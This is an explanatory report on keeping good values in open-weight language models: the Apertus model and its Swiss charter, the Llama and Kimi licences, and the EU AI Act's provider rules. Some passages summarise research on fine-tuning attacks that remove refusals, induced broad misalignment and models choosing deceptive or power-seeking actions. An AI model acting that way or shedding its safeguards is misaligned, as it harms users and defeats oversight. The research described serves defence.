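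### Why values are different

Filtering training data works much less well when the goal is to prevent a behavior. *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, discusses two earlier projects that trained models on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. After safety training, these models were sometimes easier to trick than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien's team also attacked some of them and found no consistent resistance to fine-tuning.

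They speculate that precise facts come from a small number of documents, so a filter can catch most of those documents. Toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests doesn't require precise knowledge, and a model may have to understand bad behaviour to avoid it.

Missing knowledge is also harder to restore than unwanted behaviour. Someone who wants to restore missing virology has to find the virology, but someone who wants a model to flatter its users or favour one party needs only some examples, because any capable model already knows what flattery and partisanship look like. Thirty censored answers were enough to make a small Qwen model avoid the subject of Taiwan. A developer also can't filter lying out of the training data without removing most of history and fiction, and the resulting model would presumably understand honesty less well.

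### Attempts to make a value last

Adding text to the training data might make a value last, even if removing text can't. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models of the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance*. About 1% of one model's training data consisted of millions of invented documents in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and act well. The researchers then described situations to the models and asked them to choose between two actions, one of which was deceptive, power-seeking or otherwise misaligned. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model with the added documents chose it 9% of the time. Removing text about AI from the training data instead lowered the rate only to 31%.

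The difference persisted after the usual training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When the researchers also told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the rates were 34% and 9%. The difference also persisted after further fine-tuning on 1.9 million conversations about programming and multiple-choice questions. This is the best published evidence that a value can outlast later training, but the further fine-tuning may have put little pressure on the behaviour in any of the models, since the other models' rates hardly changed either.

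Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports. All the models became broadly misaligned, much as GPT-4o did after training on insecure code. The model with the added documents was not consistently better than the rest.

In a smaller experiment, *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 3,000 documents that linked good AI with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, against 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content, but this advantage disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless, unrelated examples. Tice and colleagues used roughly a thousand times as much text, which may explain why their effect lasted longer.

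Some researchers try to protect refusals directly. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes PATCHER, a method that repeatedly simulates a harmful fine-tuning attack during safety training and adjusts the model to behave safely even after the attack. To test it, the researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on three harmful datasets and used three sets of harmful requests. Depending on the combination of dataset and request set, between 16% and 71% of the requests succeeded with PATCHER, compared with between 25% and 76% with ordinary safety training. One older defence against harmful fine-tuning did worse than ordinary training.

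None of these methods prevents someone from deliberately changing a model's values, and none of the experiments tested political balance or fairness between groups. A regulator could still ask developers to train good defaults into a model early and deeply, since that may protect users of derivatives whose makers never thought about the model's values.

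## Apertus, a publicly funded model with a charter

A government that wants good defaults in a base model usually has to ask a company for them. In Switzerland, the two federal institutes of technology, EPFL and ETH Zurich, trained a base model themselves and published the values they trained it towards. They released the model, Apertus, in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). It has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, both under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

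### Who paid and who decided

The Swiss Confederation funded the project, according to USI's *Apertus* (2025), an announcement from a participating university. Much of the support was computing time. The Swiss AI Initiative, the research network behind Apertus, received ten million processor-hours a year on Alps, the national supercomputer. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Rewiring Democracy Now*, estimate that the computing would have cost $36 million to $100 million at commercial rates. About 20 researchers worked mainly on the model for six months, and about 80 others contributed.

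The project's leaders are three scientists, Antoine Bosselut and Martin Jaggi of EPFL and Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich. Politicians have little say by design. Sanders and Schneier, who interviewed Schlag, report that the scientists don't want to take on political obligations or give up authority over their own project. The two writers support public AI but object that citizens get less control over Apertus than they would expect over a public water or electricity company.

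The scientists have a good reason to keep politicians out of these decisions, since DeepSeek's models show what can happen when a state controls a model's answers. But a team can be independent of ministers and still be accountable to someone, as public broadcasters often are. For now, the people who built Apertus make the final decisions about its values.

### What anyone can inspect

Outsiders can inspect much more of Apertus than of most open-weight models. *Apertus*, the project's technical report (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), lists what the team published besides the weights: the training code, scripts for rebuilding the training data, the tests, and snapshots of the model from different stages of training. Outsiders can also see what the team left out of the data. For example, the team excluded text from websites that had asked not to be used for AI training, even if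 they asked after the text was collected. This removed about 8% of the English data and 4% of the non-English data, according to *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* (Schlag, 2026).

The team also tested the model for dangerous knowledge after disabling its refusals, because it expected users of an open model to do the same. The altered model gave fragments of instructions for household weapons, but nothing more useful than what is easily available elsewhere.

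The second version, Apertus 1.5, is less fully documented. When the team released it in July 2026, they had not yet published the technical report. AIAL, a research group that grades the training-data summaries required by EU law, gave the new summary a C and a C+ in *Apertus v1.5*. The project has also changed how it describes Apertus. In June 2026 its website, Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*, advertised Apertus as "Compliant at Scale" and built to meet the requirements of the EU AI Act. By November the heading on the new site, Swiss AI Initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science*, was "Responsible at Scale", and the text below it no longer mentioned the Act.

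### The Swiss AI Charter

The Swiss AI Charter sets out in just over two pages how the model should behave. Version 1.0, from August 2025, has 11 articles of three to nine clauses each. Many of the clauses would suit any chatbot. For example, the model should admit when it doesn't know something, refuse harmful requests and make clear that it is an AI.

Other clauses are more recognisably Swiss. Under Article 7, the model should favour consensus over winner-take-all outcomes, prefer local and decentralised solutions, and encourage "steady, careful steps instead of abrupt or radical shifts". The last of these is a political position, though a Swiss voter may find it uncontroversial. Someone campaigning for rapid change, in Switzerland or anywhere else people download Apertus, could reasonably call it a bias.

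The Apertus team wrote the charter and then asked the public about it. Hernández-Cano and colleagues recruited 163 Swiss residents through an online survey service and an ETH laboratory, and analysed answers from the roughly 88% who passed an attention check. Respondents read each article and said how often chatbots should follow it. On average, 71.8% answered "always" and 19% "usually". The team reports 97.3% agreement, excluding respondents who were neutral or unsure; including them lowers the figure to about 91%.

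This is real support, but the survey was an easy test, because most people will agree that a chatbot should be accurate and polite. The Swiss respondents judged whole articles, so the results don't show whether they liked the clause about radical shifts. They also could not propose a different rule. They ranked evidence and sound reasoning as the most important article, and placed collective decision-making, the most distinctively Swiss part of the charter, among the least important.

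The team promised to open the charter to wider participation. In May 2026 Schlag was still presenting it as "our current view" of how AI models should behave. The July model card for version 1.5 refers readers to an "Apertus Charter" without mentioning any public role in it. (A model card is the page of documentation that accompanies a model's files.)

In November 2025, EPFL's AI centre organised something more ambitious, a citizens' assembly on AI, with the University of Geneva and Demoscan (EPFL AI Center, *Citizen's Assembly on AI*). Forty participants deliberated for four days and produced 20 proposals. In the accompanying survey, 57% of respondents trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, while 10% trusted technology companies to do so. A similar assembly could examine the charter clause by clause.

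### How the charter entered training

The charter directly shaped only part of the training. Hernández-Cano and colleagues first separated politically or morally controversial prompts from ordinary ones. For ordinary prompts, an existing scoring model rated the answers for general quality, without reference to the charter.

For each controversial prompt, the team collected answers from other language models, some answering as invented characters and others as a character based on the charter. It added ten answers from Apertus. The team then gave Alibaba's Qwen3-32B the full charter and had it score every answer from 1 to 9, then compare the five best in pairs.

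The team used these scores to train Apertus with QRPO, whichturns each score into a percentile, meaning the share of Apertus's own ten answers that scored no higher. An answer that matches or beats nine of the ten gets 0.9. Training makes answers with high percentiles more likely and those with low percentiles less likely. A constant in the formula limits how far the model can move from its starting point.

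A Chinese model judged answers against Swiss values, which is odd given that researchers had found traces of Chinese state guidance in models built on Qwen. To test the judge, the team had Qwen3-32B make good answers progressively worse and checked whether the scores fell. This can show that the judge recognises a bad answer, but not that Qwen understands neutrality as Swiss people do. Schlag later mentioned several judging models, which should reduce the influence of any one model.

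Publishing a standard also doesn't guarantee that the model meets it. The charter prohibits Apertus from reinforcing harmful stereotypes, yet Ibrahim (2025), in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts*, reported that the model reproduces biases found in large commercial systems. Because the charter is public, critics can at least point to the clause the model breaks.

The team also recommends a system prompt that includes a summary of the charter. Anyone who runs Apertus can leave it out.

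### The filter that users were asked to download

The team planned a way to change how existing copies behave. If someone asks for their personal data to be deleted after Apertus has learned it, the universities can't remove it from weights on other people's machines, but they can publish a filter for the model's output. The filter would be a file of hashes, short codes computed from pieces of text that identify the text without revealing it. A user's software would compare the model's output with the file and remove any matches. If users downloaded a new file every six months, later deletion requests would take effect on copies already in circulation.

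This was optional. The use policy, quoted in *Apertus: Swiss Open Source LLM*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, says that users "can apply" the filter and "strongly" advises them to download it every six months. One participant argued that someone who gets Apertus from a third party under Apache 2.0 needn't accept the policy at all. Some people pass it on voluntarily. For example, andreasmartin, who uploaded the converted version *apertus v1.5 8b text*, makes users accept the policy before they can download the files.

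Compliance cannot be measured because no filter was available to download. In late July 2026, almost eleven months after release, the model card for the first version, Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus 70B 2509*, still stated that "no output filter is provided" and told users to check back regularly.

With version 1.5, the team changed what it asks users to do. According to the new model card, Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the team will try to handle deletion requests by updating the filters on its training data and releasing new weights at least twice a year. It strongly advises users to download the new weights every six months. This is considerably more work than downloading a small file, since a company may have to test the new model or repeat its own fine-tuning before it can switch.

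New weights may not delete the data either. The team made version 1.5 by training version 1.0 further, on 4 trillion more tokens for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger. Removing a person's details from the new data doesn't erase what the model learned from the old data. The original training used a method that makes the model less likely to repeat text word for word, so the remaining risk may be small, but a person who asked for deletion can't be sure the data is gone.

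### Oversight through successive versions

Releasing a new version is the main way a public developer can correct an open model's defaults. The developer revises the charter, retrains the model, publishes the result and hopes people switch to it.

Updates to Apertus are slow. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o across ChatGPT, whereas Apertus 1.5 followed the first version by almost eleven months, although the team had aimed for spring. In May 2026 Schlag expected version 2.0 to come out later that year, but by September the official plan was for 2027, according to Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* To keep its promise of two releases a year, the team would have to publish new weights by late January 2027.

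Old versions also stay in circulation. Apertus had 2.7 million downloads by May 2026 and had just passed four million by early September. Roughly two-thirds of its first-year downloads therefore came before the corrected version, 1.5, was available. About a month after that release, the commercial host Friendli still listed version 1.0, with the Swiss AI Initiative's notice about the missing filter.

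There are few figures on how long people keep using superseded models, but the Apertus project provides an example. In 2025 it scored answers to ordinary prompts with a model built on Meta's Llama 3.1, although Meta had already released Llama 4. The scoring model ranked highly on the relevant tests. An old base model can stay in use for years this way, inside derivatives that people choose for their performance.

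Performance also determines whether people upgrade. Liip, a Zurich software company, told Ibrahim that version 1.5 follows instructions better and more often declines to answer when it lacks information. Users want such improvements for their own reasons, but they have much less reason to install a version that only improves political balance or adds a refusal. A public developer therefore has good reason to release corrections together with new abilities.

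Keeping Apertus open to full inspection makes it harder to retire old versions. Researchers can check how the model changed only if the old weights stay available, and the team also publishes intermediate snapshots. Withdrawing an old version would encourage people to move to the new one, but it would also remove part of the public record.

### Singapore's derivative

AI Singapore, a government programme, develops the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages and trained the earliest ones from scratch. Sanders and Schneier report that its more recent models are largely fine-tuned versions of models from Google and Alibaba, which saves money but means AI Singapore can't examine the training data of the models it builds on.

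AI Singapore has since built a version on Apertus. Its representative Leslie Teo told Ibrahim that it chose Apertus because researchers sometimes need to know exactly what data went into a model and how its developers trained it. Teo also acknowledged that full openness reduces performance somewhat because it rules out using some data. The Swiss team's openness therefore helps a public body on another continent, but the team doesn't control the version built there. If the team corrects a fault in Apertus, AI Singapore has to decide whether to repeat its own work on the corrected model.

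### Copies in use

Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, told Ibrahim that he knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 derivatives. The team learns of some because it asks builders to write in. It also collects the email address and username of anyone who downloads version 1.5 from its Hugging Face page. It could use that list to announce a correction, but the list won't include people who get a copy elsewhere.

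The team got its first direct feedback from real-world use in September 2026, a year after the release. *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026) describes an agreement with Proton, a Swiss company that specialises in privacy. Proton offers Apertus 1.5 in its chatbot, and users can choose to send the researchers anonymised comments on its answers. The conversations stay encrypted. The comments should reveal faults that annoy users, but they are less likely to reveal flattery, which users tend to enjoy.

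Public ownership has thus given Apertus a published standard and made the model unusually easy to judge against that standard. But it doesn't let the universities see most copies in use, or change them and check the result. The canton of Ticino, by contrast, runs an in-house translation service based on Apertus for sensitive government documents (CSCS, 2026). Because it operates the service, the canton can take all four steps of oversight there. It could do the same with a private company's open-weight model, though it would know less about how the company had trained it.

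## Llama's use policy and the licences of other open models

A developer that can't see or change the copies of its model can still set conditions in the licence, because people need permission to use the weights. In principle, these conditions could apply to every copy and derivative. For that to work, the licence has to forbid certain uses, require anyone who shares the model to include the same conditions, and let the developer revoke the permission of anyone who breaks them. Somebody also has to notice the breach and be able to sue.

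Meta has tried this with its Llama models since 2023.

### What Meta asks of people who use Llama

Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* (2025), a model page on Hugging Face, reproduces the full Llama 4 agreement. To download the files from that page, users must give their full legal name, date of birth and organisation, and accept the terms. The agreement is also meant to bind anyone who uses or distributes any part of the model, whether or not they clicked to accept it.

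Llama's licence includes a separate acceptable use policy, so breaking the policy breaks the licence. Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* banned military uses, and Meta kept that ban for Llama 3, along with bans on espionage, nuclear applications and creating malware.

Anyone who distributes Llama, a derivative of it or a product containing either must include a copy of the agreement and display the words "Built with Llama". If they use Llama or its output to train another model and then release that model, its name must begin with "Llama". Makers of derivatives own their changes but remain bound by the agreement. If they break its terms, Meta can end the agreement, and they must then delete the model and stop using it. Any dispute goes to the courts of California.

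On paper, Meta therefore has a standard for acceptable use and a way to get a copy taken out of use. It is much less able to find out how people use the model. The agreement gives Meta no right to inspect licensees' systems and doesn't require them to report their use. Instead, Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* lists an email address where anyone can report violations. Meta also can't order a licensee to install a corrected version. It could threaten to end the licence of a company that refused, but only if the company had broken a term.

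### ChatBIT

In November 2024, Reuters reported a clear breach of the military ban. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) described a paper published that June by six researchers at three Chinese institutions. Two of the institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers built ChatBIT by fine-tuning a Llama model with 13 billion weights on about 100,000 military dialogue records. They designed it to gather and process intelligence and to inform operational decisions, and hoped to extend it to strategic planning and command.

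Reuters identified the base model as Llama 2 but gave its release date as February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama. This leaves some doubt about which of Meta's licences applied.

It's also unclear how good ChatBIT was. Its makers wrote that it outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but they didn't explain how they had measured this or say whether anyone had put it into service. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. The comparison is a little unfair to a fine-tuned model, but a dataset of that size probably changed how ChatBIT talked more than what it could do.

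Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was unauthorised and contrary to the use policy. Under terms like those of Llama 4, Meta could have ended the researchers' licence, demanded that they delete the model, and sued in California. It would have needed Chinese authorities to enforce an American judgment against a Chinese military institute. Even if it had won, Meta could not have checked that the files were gone. Pomfret and Pang mention no demand for deletion or legal action, and note that Meta has few ways to enforce its terms because the models are public. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, also describes enforcing the military ban as a challenge.

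The breach became known because the researchers published a paper about it. Published papers also revealed two other projects that Reuters found, one on electronic warfare at a Chinese aviation company and one on policing. A military laboratory that didn't publish its work would have been much harder to catch.

Outsiders can't easily tell how often developers enforce their use policies, because a letter ending a licence stays private unless one side publishes it. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reported that only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them. Those figures come from 2023 and include companies that run hosted models, which can close a customer's account, an option that developers of open weights don't have.

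### The 500 most-downloaded models

Most developers of popular open models don't attempt what Meta does. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026.

Nearly all of the models had a model card, and 85% had a stated licence. Permissive licences covered 61.4% of the models, including 223 under Apache 2.0. Only 106 of the cards, or 21.2%, mentioned an acceptable use policy. Most of the models with a policy (17.8% of the sample) were under custom licences that include one, such as Llama's. The rest (3.4%) were Google's Gemma models, which have a separate policy.

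The share of models with a usage policy depends heavily on how Chae and colleagues treated Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen on its website, but the researchers left it out because neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. Including it would have raised the share to about 40%. Leaving it out seems right, because someone who downloads Qwen from Hugging Face has no particular reason to know the policy exists.

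The researchers also checked whether popular models had better documentation by counting the safety-related words on each model's card and comparing the counts with downloads. Popularity explained less than 1% of the variation (R² below 0.01), while the developer's identity was a much better predictor. Meta's and Google's cards tended to contain many such words, and Qwen's few.

Counting words is a crude test, though. The list of terms for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers included every form of "capability", which developers often use to praise their models, so the 256 cards that matched it may not all contain warnings about weapons. Still, the counts give little evidence that wide use pushes developers to write down what their models should not do, or that a public body could rely on user demand to make them do so.

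### Why a use policy may not bind anyone

Chae and colleagues doubt that many existing policies would hold up in court. Their first concern is whether a person knew about the terms and agreed to them (notice and assent).

A traditional open-source licence can work without anyone's agreement, because copying software without permission infringes copyright and the licence gives permission on certain conditions. A use policy outside the licence has to work more like a contract, which people must accept. American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), for example, a federal appeals court refused to hold a customer to such terms.

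Meta's form records the agreement of people who download Llama from Meta's own page. But a user may instead get a compressed version from a third party who left out the agreement. Although Meta's terms forbid leaving it out, it would be hard to show that the user had agreed to anything.

Copyright binds even people who have never signed a contract, but it may not protect model weights. American copyright law protects works by human authors, and weights are the output of an automated training process. No court has settled the question, though Chae and colleagues think weights probably don't qualify. If they're right, Meta would have to rely mainly on contract, and someone who got Llama from a licensee who breached the contract might owe Meta nothing.

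A third difficulty arises when a developer publishes a use policy alongside a permissive licence. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights, lists all the conditions for redistribution, and doesn't require users to accept it formally. Chae and colleagues conclude that a separate policy therefore can't withdraw any of those rights. This problem affects Alibaba's Qwen and the Swiss universities' Apertus, which both have a use policy alongside an Apache licence.

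The terms can be even harder to follow for derivative models. According to Chae and colleagues, the smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 are covered by both the permissive MIT licence and the terms of the Llama or Qwen model each was built on. A user who noticed only the MIT label on a Llama-based version could easily assume that Meta's restrictions didn't apply.

### Licences written for AI models

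Responsible AI licences, or RAIL, avoid the conflict with permissive terms by making the restrictions part of the licence. BigScience, the research collaboration behind the language model BLOOM, adopted one in 2022, and the image generator Stable Diffusion uses another. People may use and change the model for any purpose the licence doesn't prohibit, and anyone who distributes a derivative must impose the same restrictions on the next user. Stable Diffusion's licence prohibits deception, discrimination and the exploitation of people, as well as some medical and legal uses.

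These licences are better drafted for the job than a policy on a website, but they don't help a developer detect a breach. According to Chae and colleagues' comparison, Stable Diffusion's licence penalises a breach by letting the developer restrict the offender's usage. The developer has no practical way to do that on someone else's computer. Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang reported on a 2024 workshop, held by the non-profit Partnership on AI with GitHub, in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*. They listed responsible AI licences among the measures open to developers but warned that the licences might have limited practical effect because they are difficult to enforce.

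Requiring developers to pass restrictions on also causes problems when they combine material from several sources. The GPL, a common open-source licence, forbids adding further restrictions to derived works. A developer who combines GPL material with a model under a RAIL licence may be unable to comply with both licences.

Chae and colleagues propose a revised Apache licence for models, with a use policy attached as an exhibit. They accept that lawsuits would be slow, expensive and difficult across borders, so they also want people to acknowledge safety information before downloading a model, communities to report misuse, and hosting platforms to remove models repeatedly linked to it.

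### When large companies must ask, or name the model

Since Llama 2, Meta has required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to request a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. Fortune (2023) called the clause an "ironic off note" in a launch that Meta had presented as generous. For Llama 4, Meta counts a company's users only around the date of the model's release, so a start-up that reaches 700 million users two years later doesn't need a separate licence. The clause seems better designed to restrict companies that are already large at release than to supervise widespread use.

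Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, began with a lighter condition. Its July 2025 licence for Kimi K2, posted on Hugging Face, was the permissive MIT licence with one addition. A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display "Kimi K2" prominently on its user interface.

Moonshot set stricter terms for Kimi K3 in July 2026. Under the licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, a company that sells access to language models and has, with its affiliates, taken in more than $20 million over any 12 months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 commercially. Large products must still display the model's name. The licence requires users to obey applicable law but does not list forbidden uses. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, a post on his programming blog, Willison (2026) notes that Moonshot calls the model "open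 weight" rather than open source.

The K3 terms are commercial, but they could do more for oversight than a long list of banned uses. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and the files take up 1.56 terabytes, so few people can run it at home. Most users will probably reach it through companies that sell access, and those companies can see their own traffic and replace the model they serve. A developer with a contract with each large seller could require sellers to report serious faults or install corrected weights. The published licence doesn't require either, and it isn't public whether Moonshot's agreements do.

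### Cursor and the missing name

Moonshot's display clause was tested in March 2026, when the American company Cursor launched Composer 2, a model for its programming tool. Cursor had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 but did not mention this in its announcement.

According to VentureBeat, a developer called Fynn found out within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a program that could read it, which revealed a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, and soon blocked it for this one too. Lee Robinson, a Cursor executive, confirmed the connection the same day, and the co-founder Aman Sanger said that not naming the base model had been a mistake. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the same month, names Kimi K2.5 and says Cursor chose it after comparing possible base models on coding knowledge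 and other tests.

It's less certain that Cursor broke the licence. In an online discussion titled *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*, a commenter quoted the K2.5 terms, which match those for K2 except for the model's name. VentureBeat wrote that Cursor might not have met this requirement at first, but gave no figure for Cursor's monthly revenue. Moonshot did not complain, and congratulated Cursor in a statement of 20 March that Willison reproduced. It said Cursor had access to the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting firm, under an "authorized commercial partnership".

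That agreement may have replaced the public terms, in which case Cursor had no duty to display the name. If the public terms did apply, a technical report would not have satisfied them, because they require the name on the product's interface. Only the companies involved can say which terms they had agreed to. Moonshot has since written such an exception into the K3 licence, so anyone who uses K3 through a certified partner is exempt from the display requirement.

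Fynn's post had 2.6 million views, and the embarrassment led Cursor to promise to name the base model next time. Legal action would have taken longer. Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, also builds on Kimi K2.5, as DeepLearning.AI reported in *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. But the discovery depended on a label that Cursor had forgotten to hide. Without it, someone would have needed a technical test to show where Composer 2 came from.

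Customers and regulators who know the base model have some idea of which faults to look for. NIST, for example, had already found that an earlier Kimi model repeated Chinese Communist Party talking points, particularly in Chinese. But they can't tell from the base model alone whether Composer 2 has the same faults. Robinson estimated that Cursor's own training accounted for about three-quarters of the computing power used to train the model, so its behaviour could have changed considerably.

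### Whose standard a licence enforces

The developer chooses the rules in a licence and can waive them. Soon after the reports about ChatBIT, Meta offered Llama to American government agencies and their contractors, including the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, for national security work. TechRadar described this as a significant change from the use policy, which still prohibited military applications. Meta itself decided to treat the American and Chinese armed forces differently, perhaps for good reasons, and the public had no formal part in the decision.

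Meta has also changed its terms between versions. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (Mitchell, 2024) compares two of these licences. The Llama 3 licence banned people from using the model's output to improve other language models. Llama 4's licence allows this, provided that the new model's name begins with "Llama". Meta does not license Llama 4 to people or companies based in the European Union, although they may use products that contain it.

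A regulator isn't a party to any of these agreements. Like anyone else, it can report violations to Meta by email, but it can't end a user's licence, make Meta enforce the policy or object when Meta grants an exception. A government could set the terms of a model that it publishes itself, but the Swiss universities gave up most of that power when they released Apertus under Apache 2.0.

These licences also govern how people use a model far more than how it behaves by default. A derivative that flattered its users or avoided questions about Taiwan could comply with all the terms described so far. Meta's policy for Chameleon, another of its models, comes closer to protecting default behaviour because it forbids removing safety measures, but it would protect only the defaults Meta had chosen.

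### The case against restricting use

The open-source movement objects to use restrictions in principle. The Open Source Definition, maintained by the non-profit Open Source Initiative, bars licences from discriminating against any field of endeavour, so an approved licence must allow weapons research as well as medical research. The OSAI Index, an academic guide to the openness of AI models, accordingly records that the Initiative does not recognise the Llama 4 licence.

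Even a requirement to display a name can be controversial. *A new kind of badgeware license?* (Maffulli, 2025) raised the Kimi K2 clause on the Initiative's mailing list within days of the model's release. "Badgeware" is software whose licence requires users to display the author's brand.

The objection is also practical. A company that builds on a restricted model has to work out whether each new product is allowed, under rules written by a firm that may also be its competitor. If it combines models, it may have to follow several lists of forbidden uses. Researchers who study dangerous behaviour may not know whether their experiments count as misuse, and cautious ones may choose another model.

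Chae and colleagues reply that the old principle fits AI models badly because some uses are risky enough to justify limits. They argue that clear, standard rules would give researchers more certainty than the present mixture of licences and policies, and that narrow bans on high-risk uses would not affect most work. They also warn that governments may impose more burdensome rules if developers set none of their own.

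This reply is most persuasive for uses that nearly everyone condemns, such as fraud or child abuse. But the law already forbids those, and a criminal is unlikely to be deterred by the threat of also losing a licence. A licence adds most when it forbids something lawful, and there it will mainly restrain companies with lawyers and a reputation to protect. It's also hardest to justify letting Meta or Moonshot set the rule in those cases. Developers have another reason to hesitate, because restricting use can disqualify them from the lighter duties that the EU AI Act gives to models under free and open-source licences.

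## The European Union's one-third rule for modified models

The EU AI Act imposes certain duties on anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever they are based and whatever terms they attach to the weights. Because these duties are set by law, they bind even people who never accepted a licence. They began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The duties fall on a model's provider, so whether they cover derivatives depends mostly on who counts as the provider.

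### Who is a provider

A provider is a person or organisation that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission interprets this definition and treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual arithmetic steps of training) and it can either produce language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion weights on a large amount of data takes roughly that many operations, so the well-known open-weight language models should all qualify.

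Uploading a model to a public site counts as placing it on the market, and the developer, not the hosting site, is then the provider. A developer can avoid this role by clearly ruling out any use in the EU, including inside other companies' products. If a company builds the model into a product for Europe anyway, that company becomes the provider. Meta's Llama 4 licence probably doesn't meet this condition, because it still lets people in the EU use products that contain the model.

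### What an open licence excuses

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence have lighter duties, unless the model is one of the most advanced.

| Duty | Open-source model | Other model | Model with systemic risk, open or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
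| A representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The Commission reasons that open models help research and innovation, and that publishing a model's weights, architecture and instructions for use already makes it fairly transparent. An open release may reveal little about the training data, so the duties on copyright and data summaries still apply.

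To qualify, the licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. The Commission rejects licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, and those that require further permission above a certain number of users. Meta's clause on companies with 700 million monthly users would fail this test, as would Moonshot's requirement that large sellers of access to Kimi K3 sign a separate agreement.

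The guidelines are a little inconsistent about whether a licence can restrict use for safety reasons. One paragraph allows no restrictions on use beyond attribution and sharing on similar terms, but a later one accepts proportionate limits on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A developer could therefore probably forbid work on biological weapons without losing the exemption, which weakens one of the objections to restrictive licences.

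Another condition of the exemption works against oversight. If a developer demands personal data in return for access, the Commission treats this like charging money, unless the developer uses the data strictly for the model's security. A developer that keeps a list of downloaders, as the Apertus team does, could use it to announce corrections but might lose the exemption, because it's unclear whether sending out corrections counts as security. A cautious developer might therefore keep no list.

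### Why the exemption ends for the most advanced models

A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so that its harms could spread widely across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. An open licence may make such a model more transparent, but it doesn't reduce the harm the model could do, so the provider must fulfil every duty in the table.

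The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. It may argue that the model isn't among the most capable despite crossing the threshold, but not that its safeguards remove the risk. This restriction makes sense for open-weight models because people can strip out safeguards cheaply.

The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing power. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told the law firm Pinsent Masons's news service that DeepSeek had shown that developers can reach frontier capabilities with less computing power.

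These duties last as long as the model is on the market and in use. A provider of open weights can meet them only in part, because it doesn't control other people's copies. It must also report serious incidents, but it will know only about those that users or journalists bring to its attention.

### A third of the original computing power

The Act recognises that people may fine-tune a model into a new one, but it doesn't specify when the person doing so becomes the new model's provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model.

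For many language models, there is a simple way to estimate training compute:

FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations training uses per weight for each token. About two are for making a prediction, and about four are for working out how to adjust the weights.

Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10^24, FLOP. This is below the 10^25 FLOP threshold for presuming systemic risk. A third of the total is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train the model on another 5 trillion tokens.

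If a company fine-tunes this model on 100 million tokens, it uses 6 × 70 billion × 100 million, or 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP. That is 1/50,000 of the compute needed to make the company a provider.

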